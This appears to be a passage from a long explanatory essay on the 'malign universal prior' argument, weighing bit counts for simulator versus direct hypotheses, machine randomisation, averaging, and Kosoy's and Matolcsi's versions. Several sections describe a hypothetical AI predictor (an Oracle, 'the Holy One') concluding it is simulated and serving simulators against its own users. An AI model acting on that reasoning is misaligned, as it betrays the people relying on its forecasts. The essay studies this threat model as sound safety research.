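The choice of machine can therefore determine whether the defence works, even when it doesn't change the sign of the gap. With a gap of 20 bits, D has about a millionth of the weight, so a threshold of one in a billion will catch the disagreement. Changing to a machine with translation constants of only 7 and 5 bits can widen the gap to 32 bits. D then has less than one part in four billion, which is below the threshold, so the system follows the simulators without stopping.

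Kosoy hoped to make the gap small enough by removing the pointers. In Kosoy's framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses describe the physical world and don't need a rule connecting them to one observer's data. Christiano doubted that this alone would get the gap below 30 bits. Kosoy replied by asking what the simulators could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis couldn't.

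In Wyeth's formula, removing the pointers eliminates r and q and leaves a gap of −A. The simulators' hypothesis would be longer by the number of bits needed to describe their own universe, whether that is 12 or 848, so the gap would be negative on every machine. Kosoy allows for one exception, in which simulators were known to prefer universes with a particular value of some physical constant, and ours had that value with no other explanation. Their hypothesis would then shorten the description of our physics, which could offset the bits needed to describe their universe.

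## Do simulators gain by knowing the machine, and can that gain be taken away?

Simulators who can work out which reference machine an inductor uses avoid some of the bits that a direct hypothesis needs. Xu guesses that this saves them 20 to 30 bits, which is at least as much as their whole lead in the running example. A designer can remove some of this advantage by making the machine hard to predict. Averaging over many machines, however, can help the simulators.

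### The gain in bits

Christiano expects an advanced civilisation to try many formal languages, including Turing machines, pointer machines and cellular automata. It would find its own universe simple to describe in some of them and complicated in others, and would concentrate on inductors that use the languages in which its universe is simple.

Concentrating helps because an output channel prints only one sequence. Simulators who want to reach many inductors have to pick one at random to imitate, so each inductor's chance shrinks as they include more. If they include a trillion and treat them all equally, the simulator hypothesis pays about 40 bits for any one of them. If they include only a million, it pays about 20. In general, when simulators keep a share f of the inductors, the number of bits gained for each one they keep is

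−log₂ f

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits a given group of simulators, so the gain is about 20 to 30 bits (the base-2 logarithms of a million and a billion). Xu also guesses that about one decision in a thousand is important, which adds about 10 bits that don't depend on the machine.

Simulators gain nothing by imitating a random subset of targets, because fewer of them will then have picked our camera. Narrowing the targets by machine avoids this problem, because the simulators who pick users of U are the ones whose universe has a short description on U.

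Suppose one universe of simulators takes 100 bits to describe on U and 140 on V, and another takes 140 on U and 100 on V. If each group divides its effort equally between an inductor using U and one using V, the first group has a weight of 2^−101 in the inductor using U. If each group imitates only the inductor whose machine suits it, that weight doubles to 2^−100. The first group loses its influence on the inductor using V, but its weight there was only 2^−141. The gain is −log₂(1/2), or one bit, because each group had been giving only half its effort to the inductor that suits it.

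Xu describes this as a trade-off in accuracy. Nobody can predict better than the universal prior on every sequence, but simulators lose no influence by predicting badly for inductors they couldn't have influenced anyway.

Knowing the machine widens the bit gap by reducing the number of bits the simulators need to find the inductor. In the formula based on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, they need q bits to find it among decision-makers. If they look only at decision-makers who use U, q falls by 20 to 30 bits. In the running example, q was 152 and the gap was 20, so the gap rises to between 40 and 50.

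Simulators gain from knowing the machine only because inductors use different machines. If every inductor used the same one, f would be one and the gain would be zero.

### The civilisation with 22 states

In Christiano's story of the 22-state Turing machine, the simulators infer the inductor's machine from their own physics. Their computer scientists use other models of computation and see nothing profound in small Turing machines. But the simulators have simulated an astronomical number of other civilisations and know that about one in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines or something equivalent.

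That such a small Turing machine describes their physics therefore looks like a clue that somebody else's definition of simplicity picked out their universe. It isn't proof, since some other simple structure could produce the same physics, and no experiment could tell the two apart. They decide to spend a tiny fraction of their resources on the possibility, which in the story is something like a billion billion years of work. Christiano points out that they could also limit the resources used by going ahead with a probability of only 1%, which would give the hypothesis a penalty of about 7 bits.

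They then sample civilisations at random and pick out the data that people feed into universal priors. They give each inductor attention in proportion to both the probability its prior assigns to their universe and how much they would value corrupting its predictions. They never learn whether anyone received the messages they send.

This rule lets us calculate when the full gain is available. A table for 22 states and two symbols has 44 entries of 7 bits each, or 308 bits. Suppose the universe this table describes takes 340 bits in the language that nearly everyone else uses, and all the decisions are equally valuable. Its description is 32 bits shorter on the Turing machine, so each inductor who uses that machine gets 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, times as much attention as an ordinary one. Such inductors are a million times rarer, but as a group they get about 4,300 times as much attention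 as everyone else. Nearly all the output therefore goes to them, and each gains the full 20 bits.

If the simulators' universe were only 10 bits shorter on the favoured machine, those inductors would each get 1,024 times the ordinary attention, a gain of about 10 bits, but together they would get only about a thousandth of the total. So the gain is roughly the smaller of −log₂ f and the number of bits by which the universe is shorter on that machine.

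The invariance theorem limits that saving. If U is the favoured machine and V is the common language, the shortest program for the universe is at most c(U,V) bits longer on V than on U. If the translation constants between all inductors' languages were 5 bits or less, knowing the machine would save the simulators at most about 5 bits. The constants between real languages seem to be hundreds of bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a saving of 20 or 30.

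### The lexical update

A direct hypothesis could also single out people who use U, but its program would then have to specify U. The forum user interstice discussed this comparison, under the name "lexical update", in *Clarifying The Malignity of the Universal Prior*, a January 2020 post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*. interstice at first thought the simulators would gain nothing, because they would have to adopt our notion of importance and then locate our world, but a reply changed interstice's mind.

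The corrected version imagines a function, Q, that takes two machines as input. It lists every place where somebody uses the second machine for a universal prior, and weights each place by its effect on worlds that are simple on the first. Suppose that the inductor uses U, that its world is simple on V, and that Q has a short program. Let t be the number of bits needed to pick the inductor out of Q's list. The costs on U, apart from Q itself, are then

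direct search: L_U(V) + L_U(U) + t

simulators: L_U(V) + t

The simulators have to care about worlds that are simple on V, which costs L_U(V) bits, but nobody has to tell them about U. The simulators who carry weight on U live in universes that are short on U, so they can work out the machine from their own physics. They save L_U(U), the length of a description of U written for U. (They also have to pay for their own universe, which this comparison leaves out.)

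A program that passes U to Q as an input has to include a description of U, even if the program itself runs on U. That description takes 232 bits in binary lambda calculus, using Tromp's self-interpreter, and 48 bits in Python, using "exec()".

Simulators needn't gain the full 232 bits on Tromp's language, because the direct hypothesis can use a longer pointer instead of defining U. If one decision-maker in a million uses U, singling out that group adds only 20 bits. The simulators' advantage from knowing the machine is therefore at most the number of bits added by whichever method adds fewer. With Xu's range for f, the pointer adds fewer in both languages, so the estimate of 20 to 30 bits stands. Defining U would add fewer only if users of U were much rarer, which for Python means fewer than one in 2^48.

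Wyeth's upper bound of e bits on the gap also has to increase, to e plus 20 to 30 bits, because the definition of intelligence that a direct hypothesis reuses doesn't specify which decision-makers use U.

### Could a program make the update without simulators?

Cohen's honest search program makes the anthropic update in its own code. To include the part of the update about machines, the program needs a copy of the universal prior, which adds overhead. Cohen thought the simulators would have the same overhead, but Christiano thought they would avoid it.

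interstice's calculation favours Christiano on this item, since the search program has to pay for a description of U and the simulators don't. It doesn't decide the whole comparison. The simulators have costs of their own, such as guessing how to control the output, and Cohen's estimates put these far above the cost of the search.

Christiano also described a second possible advantage, separate from knowing the machine. Simulators might have a better idea than the inductor of which worlds are real or important, instead of relying on which worlds have short descriptions in a programming language. Cohen had been granting them this for the sake of argument, but he didn't think it would be very hard to give the search program the same improved prior.

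### Does a long record use up the gain?

By the time an inductor makes an important decision, its data will probably show which machine it uses. Xu includes this among the facts the data would contain. Every hypothesis that still fits the data must have predicted those facts correctly, so simulators may no longer seem to benefit from having known them.

Simulators that know the machine still benefit, because they gained their advantage when the record revealed the machine. Suppose two groups of simulators start with equal weight, one imitating users of every machine and the other only users of U. Once the record identifies U, the first group loses all but a millionth of its weight, while the second loses nothing. The second group keeps this 20-bit advantage until the critical moment, even if nothing later in the record separates the two groups.

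The same elimination removes direct programs that read data from a decision-maker with another machine. D remains because its pointer leads to a decision-maker who uses U. The 500 bits of D already include any bits needed to single out a user of U. A comparison of D with S must therefore count the 20-bit saving once, in the length of S, and not again when the record identifies the machine.

### Can simulators study a prior that they can't compute?

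Simulators in a computable universe can't run the exact prior or simulate anyone who does, so nostalgebraist asks in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* what they are supposed to look for. If they look for people who use a computable substitute, they learn how to influence the substitute, but their behaviour affects the exact prior. The argument works only if the substitute and the exact prior are connected in some way.

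Timing is also a problem. The substitute runs many programs, and one of them has to be the simulators' own universe. Their simulation of the inductor therefore contains a copy of themselves, which contains another inductor, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above because it has to compute irrelevant galaxies. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the inductor reads their output, that moment may be far in their own past, too late for them to choose what to send.

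Commenters replying to nostalgebraist say that the simulators can reason about inductors without running them in full. One gives the example of ten experts advising a government, where an expert can guess which signs of competence the government will trust, and exploit them, without building copies of the government and the other nine experts. The same commenter says that chess programs, which have to account for an opponent who is anticipating their moves, can play well even if they treat the moves deep in their analysis as random.

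nostalgebraist answers that small errors sometimes change the whole character of a problem. The boundary layer of air around a wing takes up almost no space, but a calculation that omits it gets the wing's interaction with the air badly wrong. Here each level contains a rougher approximation than the last, and nobody has worked out whether the errors settle down or grow.

The commenter also suggests modelling the situation with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. It avoids paradox by answering at random when it has to. A critic replies that if simulators react to predictions about themselves, the only consistent message may be noise. The commenter answers that this depends on how many outcomes are consistent. If the simulators have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the situation already fixes 99 of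 the 100 bits. Neither side has a formal model of the case, so the question is still open.

This objection seems to apply less to the machine part of the update than to the rest. To discover that their universe has a short program on U, simulators only have to find one. Its length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest such program, and they can establish this without knowing the prior. Surveying the languages that other civilisations favour is an enormous project, but it doesn't require anything uncomputable.

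The simulators would also have to know how inductors approximate the prior, and nostalgebraist's objection is stronger here. A practical method would probably penalise slow programs. Under the speed prior, which Xu discusses, the penalty in bits is the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time. Both D and S run whole universes, so only the ratio of their running times matters. S loses about 10 bits relative to D if it takes a thousand times as many steps, and about 40 if it takes a trillion times as many. The 40-bit loss is larger than the largest gain from knowing the machine on Xu's figures.

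### Drawing the machine at random

Xu suggests that an inductor could let very precise historical data determine its machine. Simulators would then have to reproduce that history in detail to learn which machine to expect. If this took too many resources, no group could be confident of having the right machine, and perhaps none would try to influence the decision.

Suppose a designer lists 2^k machines and draws one at random, and each machine on the list is the favourite of some group of simulators. Whichever machine is drawn, one group will be well placed. But before the draw, that group gave its machine only a 2^−k chance of being used. Under Christiano's rule, it therefore gives the inductor 2^−k times as much attention as it would if it were certain of the machine, so S loses k bits.

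A one-in-a-million gain is worth 20 bits, so 20 coin tosses are enough to cancel it. A one-in-a-billion gain takes 30 tosses. In the running example, 20 tosses would reduce the gap from 40 bits to 20. The odds would still be a million to one in the simulators' favour, because the draw doesn't affect their other savings.

More tosses might remove those too, but the loss can't exceed the number of bits by which the simulators' universe has a shorter description on the machine that suits it best than on other machines. If that number is 32, even a thousand tosses would only reduce a gap of 40 bits to 8. Beyond that point, the simulators have reason to imitate the inductor because of the other machines it might be using.

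Xu says the proposal assumes that simulating a very precise history is difficult, which may not be true in every universe. Simulators who can match a billion bits from a camera have already reproduced much of our history, so the rule would have to depend on facts that are harder to work out than the camera record.

It also assumes that the different groups of simulators can't coordinate. Xu thinks they might do so acausally, meaning each group works out what the others would agree to, without any contact, and does its part. Suppose there are 1,024 machines and 1,024 groups. A group acting alone has one chance in 1,024 of benefiting from its effort. If all the groups agree to push for the same compromise, each benefits whichever machine is chosen. Each then has reason to treat the inductor as if its own machine were certain, and the 10-bit loss disappears.

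A designer could toss coins instead of relying on history, and then no simulation could predict the result. But this works only if the results stay out of the inductor's data. If the camera films the tosses, D needs k more bits to print them. S also loses k bits, because the simulators are imitating one of 2^k equally likely records, so the gap between them doesn't change. The table shows the possibilities for a draw among 2^k machines when k is below the limit described above.

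| How the designer draws the machine | Extra bits for D | Extra bits for S | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From history that the simulators can compute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From history that they can't afford to compute | 0 | k | −k |
| By coin tosses that stay out of the record | 0 | k | −k |
| By coin tosses that the record shows | k | k | 0 |
| By hidden tosses, if the simulators coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

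Keeping the tosses hidden may be difficult in practice. An inductor with a lot of data about the world is likely to come across facts about its own design, as Xu expects.

### Averaging over machines

Instead of drawing one machine, a designer could use all of them and average their predictions. Young studies this under the name hierarchical Solomonoff induction. Each universal machine U_i gets a weight w_i, and the averaged prior is

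M(x) = Σ w_i M_{U_i}(x)

No general procedure can tell which machines are universal, so nobody can list exactly the universal ones. Young proves that this doesn't matter, because a list that also includes other machines yields the same class of priors.

The average is itself a universal prior, and a simple construction shows this for a finite list. Suppose there are 1,024 machines with equal weights. A new machine can read 10 bits, use them to choose a machine from the list, and pass it the rest of the input. If the input comes from coin flips, the new machine chooses each machine on the list equally often, so its prior is exactly the average. It is universal because fixing the first 10 bits makes it behave like any chosen machine on the list. Leike and Hutter's lemma about mixtures gives a similar result for a universal prior combined with a single other hypothesis.

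Averaging therefore replaces the reference machine with a new one, and simulators can look for inductors who use the new one as they would for users of any other machine. Their gain is again −log₂ f, where f is now the share of inductors who use this particular average.

Young also proves that the average accumulates less than −log₂ w_i more bits of surprise than machine U_i would on the same data. With 2^k equally weighted machines, this limit is k bits. The guarantee is reassuring if the direct hypothesis does well on U_i, but it applies equally to the machine that suits the simulators best. The simulators' weight in the average is at least 2^−k times their weight on that machine, and they don't have to guess anything to get it.

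Suppose that the direct hypothesis, D, takes 500 bits on all 1,024 machines, while the simulators' hypothesis, S, takes 480 on one and 700 on the rest. If the designer draws a machine at random, S has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leading, and otherwise D leads by 200 bits. If the designer averages over the machines instead, D keeps a weight of 2^−500, and S gets a 1,024th of 2^−480, which is 2^−490. S then always leads by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to one.

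A longer list makes averaging safer in this example, because it penalises a hypothesis that is short on only a few of the machines. With 2^30 machines, S falls to 2^−510 and the direct hypothesis leads by 10 bits.

But different machines may favour different simulators. If each machine on the list has its own group that takes 480 bits on that machine, the average includes all the groups. Each group has a weight of 2^−510 and there are 2^30 groups, so their total weight is 2^−480. The simulators as a whole are then 20 bits ahead again, however long the list is.

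Those groups may want different things, and their false predictions could cancel out. Xu considers this objection for a single machine and replies that one simple universe may hold most of the influence there. The reply is weaker for an average that gives thousands of groups equal weight. Xu also suggests that rivals could take turns by chance. If 1,024 groups each take part with a probability of one in 1,024, an average of one group will take part in each decision. With 1,024 machines on the list, a lone participant would have a weight of 2^−490 against 2^−500 for D, which is enough to control the prediction.

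In Young's scheme, observing a record x multiplies each machine's weight by the probability the machine assigned to x. This raises the relative weight of any machine that predicted the record well, including the rigged ones. V, which has the simulator program built in, assigned the record a probability of about one half, while U assigned it about 2^−480, so V's weight rises by a factor of about 2^479 relative to U's. V′, which has the direct program built in, gains just as much, so the record doesn't help the designer choose between V and V′.

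The result depends on the starting weights of V and V′. If these were equal and not vanishingly small, the two machines end with equal weights, and the inductor gives the simulators' false bit a probability of about one half. If each rigged machine instead started with a weight that reflected the length of its built-in program, about 2^−480 for V and 2^−500 for V′, the simulators keep the 20-bit advantage they had on U. Young acknowledges that the scheme depends on its starting weights in the same way that ordinary Solomonoff induction depends on its machine.

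## Does the argument need a reference machine, and what makes a prediction wrong if none is privileged?

Some people who take the malign-prior argument seriously think it doesn't depend on the universal prior. In their view, any sufficiently capable predictor could conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and would then make predictions that suit whoever it thinks controls the simulation. Changing the reference machine or giving up Solomonoff induction wouldn't prevent this.

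### Kosoy's three conditions

Kosoy takes this position in a review under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu suggests in the post that the problem may not matter in the real world, since the prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy thinks this mistakes a convenient model for the cause. Solomonoff induction makes the argument easy to state because it can run whole universes, but Kosoy expects the same trouble for any powerful AI that meets three conditions:

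1. It favours simple explanations.
2. Its hypotheses are directly about its own observations and actions. Kosoy calls such an AI Cartesian.
3. It can reason well enough to estimate which civilisations arise in simple universes and what they would choose to simulate.

In Kosoy's story, wizards summon you to save their world and call you the Holy One. You have great intelligence but no memories. You work out the laws of this world, which are simple, and supposing that you are in a simulation does little to explain them. But the laws don't explain why you see the world as the Holy One and not as a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. Simulators would have a reason to single out the Holy One, and they would write that point of view into the simplest parts of their universe that they could control. You conclude that simulators are your real summoners, and you start serving them.

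A hypothesis about one's own observations needs a pointer to those observations, which Kosoy calls a bridge rule. The simulator hypothesis, S, specifies this pointer in fewer bits than the direct hypothesis, D.

Kosoy offers this as an informal picture and leaves the formal analysis for later. The simplicity condition needs that analysis most, because an explanation is simple only in some language. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows how little we can say without choosing a language. At most 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more, since otherwise the total would exceed one, and a similar limit holds for any other threshold. So if there are infinitely many programs, the very long ones must all have tiny probabilities, whichever prior we use.

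This bias towards short programs is unavoidable but very weak. Carlsmith points out that a prior could give longer programs more probability than shorter ones up to any length we choose, as long as the trend eventually reversed. Such a prior could prefer a 500-bit program to a 480-bit one. Simulators can gain 20 bits on a predictor only if the predictor has a much more specific bias, and that bias depends on a language.

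The language can also weaken Kosoy's condition about observations. Suppose a designer builds the concept of a decision-maker into the machine, so that D needs only 160 bits to locate the inductor instead of 300. The simulators still need 280 bits: 152 to find the inductor among decision-makers and 128 to describe their own universe. Their 20-bit lead becomes a 120-bit deficit, which is more than the 20 to 30 bits they might save by knowing the machine. The hypotheses are still about the inductor's own data, and the inductor can still reason about simulators equally well. Nobody knows how to write such a concept in a few bits, but the example suggests that the three conditions make the problem possible rather than certain.

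Kosoy's conditions do change where the language comes from. An ideal inductor has a reference machine that somebody picked. Kosoy thinks the problem also applies to neural networks, whose bias comes from their design and training. We may not be able to write that bias down as a universal machine, in which case we can't count the bits on either side.

One commenter under Kosoy's review doubts that any argument about simulators could make a sensible person more than 95% confident, because the person would still wonder whether they were thinking about the right thing. If we reserve 5% for the ordinary explanation, the odds for the simulators can't exceed 19 to 1, a gap of about 4 bits in any language. An ideal inductor has no such reserve, because its programs already have their weights. A designer who wanted to add one would need a program that could recognise ordinary explanations.

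### Matolcsi's Oracle

David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) is a more radical attempt to do without a reference machine. In its example, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that tries to make accurate predictions, and a neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis, first if they go to war and then if they give in.

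By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice, since the humans would almost certainly win. But the Oracle also considers that it may be in a simulation. Simulating an Oracle at a decisive moment takes little compute, because the simulators only have to supply what the Oracle observes, so there could be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. Human values seem unusual to the Oracle and the aliens' values more typical, so it expects most simulators to favour the aliens. The simulators can reward the answer they want by showing the Oracle a satisfied President.

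Suppose there are 99 simulated Oracles for every real one. In the real world the President would approve of war with a probability of 90% and of giving in with a probability of 20%. If the simulators always show approval after surrender and never after war, the Oracle's answers are

war: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%

giving in: 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 99.2%

The calculation counts Oracles and treats them all alike, without using programs or their lengths. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) examines a rule of this kind, which divides the probability of each possible world evenly among the positions an observer could occupy in it. For a finite world whose contents we know, the rule gives the same answer in every language.

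The Oracle, however, has to guess how many civilisations run simulations and what they value, so it needs a prior over possibilities that it can't observe. Some commenters think the guess is hopeless because living in a simulation is about equally good evidence for almost any set of values. Matolcsi concedes that this part is speculative, but expects a superintelligence to learn at least something about the simulators' values and thinks that would be enough.

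Counting also breaks down if the universe is infinite. With infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, we could sort them into groups of one real and nine simulated, which suggests that 10% are real, or into groups of nine real and one simulated, which suggests 90%. Matolcsi therefore agrees that the Oracle needs a measure, meaning a set of weights that add up to one. The usual proposal gives less weight to universes with longer descriptions, and then weights the moments within each universe the same way. This is roughly the universal prior again, and the description lengths of both universes and moments depend on a reference machine.

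Matolcsi is comfortable with weighting universes this way but finds weighting moments very odd. A friend of Matolcsi's who accepts weighting moments remarked that humanity must have greatly benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because people near such a conspicuous event are easier to specify. A commenter replied that the hottest objects are still astronomical, but that doesn't make the weighting less odd. Carlsmith similarly asks why we are people and not quarks if we are more likely to be things with short descriptions.

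Matolcsi regards the two arguments as essentially the same, and thinks we needn't worry about whether life can evolve in a tiny Turing machine. The simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. However, how much that helps can depend on whether we count the simulations or weight them by description length. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles, and locating any one of them takes 20 bits more than locating the real one. If we count them equally, the odds are a million to one that the Oracle is simulated, but under the universal prior the odds are about even. On a machine where the difference was 10 bits, they would be about a thousand to one.

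So the simpler argument avoids needing a reference machine only by assuming a finite universe and equal weights. It still shows that the problem of simulators can arise without an unusual formalism. Carlsmith similarly observes that anyone who uses Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, may find that a world containing simulations is simpler than the world they thought they lived in, whether or not they use Turing machines.

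### Would it be a mistake to expect simulators?

If Matolcsi and Kosoy are right that a good reasoner could reach this conclusion, it is less clear that the conclusion is a fault. Wyeth held this view before writing *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Wyeth thought the universal prior was a sound way to form beliefs, so if it gave real weight to being in a simulation whose owners would interfere, we should too, and nobody was being attacked.

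Wyeth changed this view after seeing that the universal prior leaves out the fact that whoever makes predictions about our universe is part of it. An ideal inductor doesn't assume that it is running on a computer, so receiving a robot's data is as unexpected under its prior as looking out of a rock would be for us. Wyeth compares the simulator hypothesis to an argument for God, in which it is surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in us. This might persuade somebody who never thought of minds as part of nature.

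This lets us identify a mistake without deciding which machine is correct, because every universal prior omits the same fact. The number of bits D loses from the omission still depends on the machine.

Apart from this omission, it is hard to say what would make one universal prior better than another. Carlsmith imagines rigging a machine so that its shortest programs print the observation that your desk is about to turn into an elephant. Its user would expect an elephant and could correctly say that the machine was only finitely worse than any other. Carlsmith compares this defense to a student who didn't hand in homework explaining that it would have been done in some finite amount of time.

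One response is that some things are simpler than others independently of any language, and that sufficiently intelligent beings anywhere could agree on which. Carlsmith calls this simplicity realism. If it were true, there would be a correct prior, and a machine would be wrong to the extent that its prior differed from the correct one. Carlsmith is somewhat skeptical, since the view may mistake a habit of human brains for a fact about all possible worlds.

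Trusting only what all universal machines agree on would not always protect us from bad predictions. *Probabilities are not the right concept* cites a puzzle by Wei Dai in which trustworthy aliens tell us that they own a halting oracle, a device that can answer questions no computer program can. The universal prior includes only computable universes, so on every machine it gives their claim a probability of zero, which seems far too confident however trustworthy the aliens are.

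### A predictor or a measure of worlds?

Whether it is a mistake to expect simulators also depends on what the universal prior is for. If it is a tool for prediction, its programs are only a means of calculating what the camera will record. Christiano, in the comments on Cohen's critique, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, says that nobody is running all these programs. The simulators are imagined by whoever reasons about the prior. Christiano adds that the argument fails if imagined civilisations have no reason to act on this. If no other universes exist, S is a fiction with a short program. If an inductor then predicts the simulators' false bit, the camera will record the true one, and the prediction will be wrong in the ordinary sense.

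But calling the bit false assumes that the data come from D. If other universes exist and simulators are supplying the data, the next bit will be the one S prints, and the inductor will be right. D and S agree on the whole record, so we can't tell from it which case we are in.

We could try to avoid this by scoring the prior over everyone who uses it, as Christiano does in the original argument. On average over all the people anywhere who feed data into a universal prior before an important decision, no forecast can beat one that matches the true frequencies of their data. Simulators can adopt that forecast until they decide to lie. This average works as a standard, but we have to say how much each person counts, and if there are infinitely many people, we need a measure again.

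The other way to understand the prior is as a measure of the worlds themselves. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai lists two possibilities. Some worlds may be more real than others, and probabilities represent how real each one is. Or all possible worlds may be real, and probabilities represent how much we care about each. The second option is less strange than it sounds, because our choices depend only on the products of probabilities and values.

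If program lengths on U measured how real each world is, Wyeth's earlier view would be correct. In the running example, S would be a million times as real as D, and an inductor would be right to expect the simulators' bit. But Dai doubts that any familiar measure of simplicity is the right one. People chose universal Turing machines because they are useful for thinking about practical computers, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched how real each world is or how much we care about it.

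Even correct probabilities can lead to bad decisions if the stakes differ. Matolcsi considers this the Oracle's main failing. In the example with 99 simulated Oracles for every real one, suppose war is better by a million units of value in the real world, where territory lasts, and giving in is better by one unit in each short simulation. War then has an expected advantage of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units, against 0.99 for giving in. The humans should go to war because it has the higher expected value, but they asked only for the probability of the President's approval, which is far higher if they give in.

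Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to personal life and sees a decent chance that simulators will soon put a message in the sky thanking Matolcsi for the work. But Matolcsi would refuse to bet $100 on it, because the money would be worthless if the simulation were about to end. Simulators could still change the right decision by offering something of real value in their own universe, which Matolcsi would consider a fair deal, not a trick.

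### Malign as a mismatch

These cases suggest a meaning for "malign" that doesn't require a correct machine. An inductor weights S and D by their program lengths on U. The person who relies on its predictions weights them too, by how real they take each world to be and how much is at stake there. The prior is malign for that person if simulators whose aims differ from the person's dominate the inductor's weights but not the person's.

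Suppose the gap on U is 20 bits in the simulators' favour, while the person would put it at −10 bits. Acting on the simulators' prediction gains one unit if S is true and loses one if D is true. The action has an expected gain of about 0.999998 by the inductor's weights, but an expected loss of about 0.998 by the person's. A person who takes it makes a mistake by their own standards, whether or not those standards are objectively correct.

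If the person's weights come from a universal prior on some other machine, the invariance theorem limits this mismatch, though the constants between real languages seem large enough to allow far more than 30 bits. If the weights also depend on something like the number of people affected, they needn't match any universal prior, and the theorem doesn't limit the mismatch.

Christiano's story of the 22-state Turing machine contains a similar mismatch. The simulators attach no special importance to such machines, and they suspect that the inductor's user may live in a more important world than theirs. The user may agree, but the inductor's language still gives most of the weight to the simulators' universe. This mismatch makes the attack worthwhile because the simulators can give up a little of what they value least to influence what they value more.

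A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes a more formal definition. An agent in a simpler world, with different goals, is malign towards a predictor if the predictor gives the real world less probability than a world where that agent simulates the predictor's observations to influence the predictor. In the running example, this means the bit gap is positive. But the definition assumes we know which world is real. Replacing "real" with the user's own weights avoids this assumption, but makes malignity relative to a user as well as to a machine.

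It also means that a prior can be wrong in the other direction, by giving the simulators too little weight. V′, the machine with the true physics built in, puts the simulators 480 bits behind. Someone who on reflection would put them 20 bits ahead should consider its predictions mistaken, even though the simulators can't control them, because V′ gives almost no weight to a possibility that this person takes seriously.

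It is harder to say where the person's weights come from. Another commenter under Wyeth's post points out that malign hypotheses look like beliefs about the world to the agent that holds them, and an agent can't set its beliefs aside when it decides what to do. If we could state our own weights precisely, we would use them as the prior and the mismatch would disappear. We use a universal prior because we can't state them, which also makes it hard to check whether a surprising prediction is an attack or a discovery.

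People also disagree about whether an objective measure of reality exists. Matolcsi finds it plausible that one does. A commenter replies that choosing a prior over worlds is more like choosing an ethics, although mathematics may make some choices much more attractive than others. A third participant doubts that any coherent measure exists in the most general case, which would leave both probability and expected value undefined. Carlsmith is wary of treating simplicity as a matter of what we care about, at least when someone adds the idea as an afterthought, because it would mean rethinking what having a belief is.
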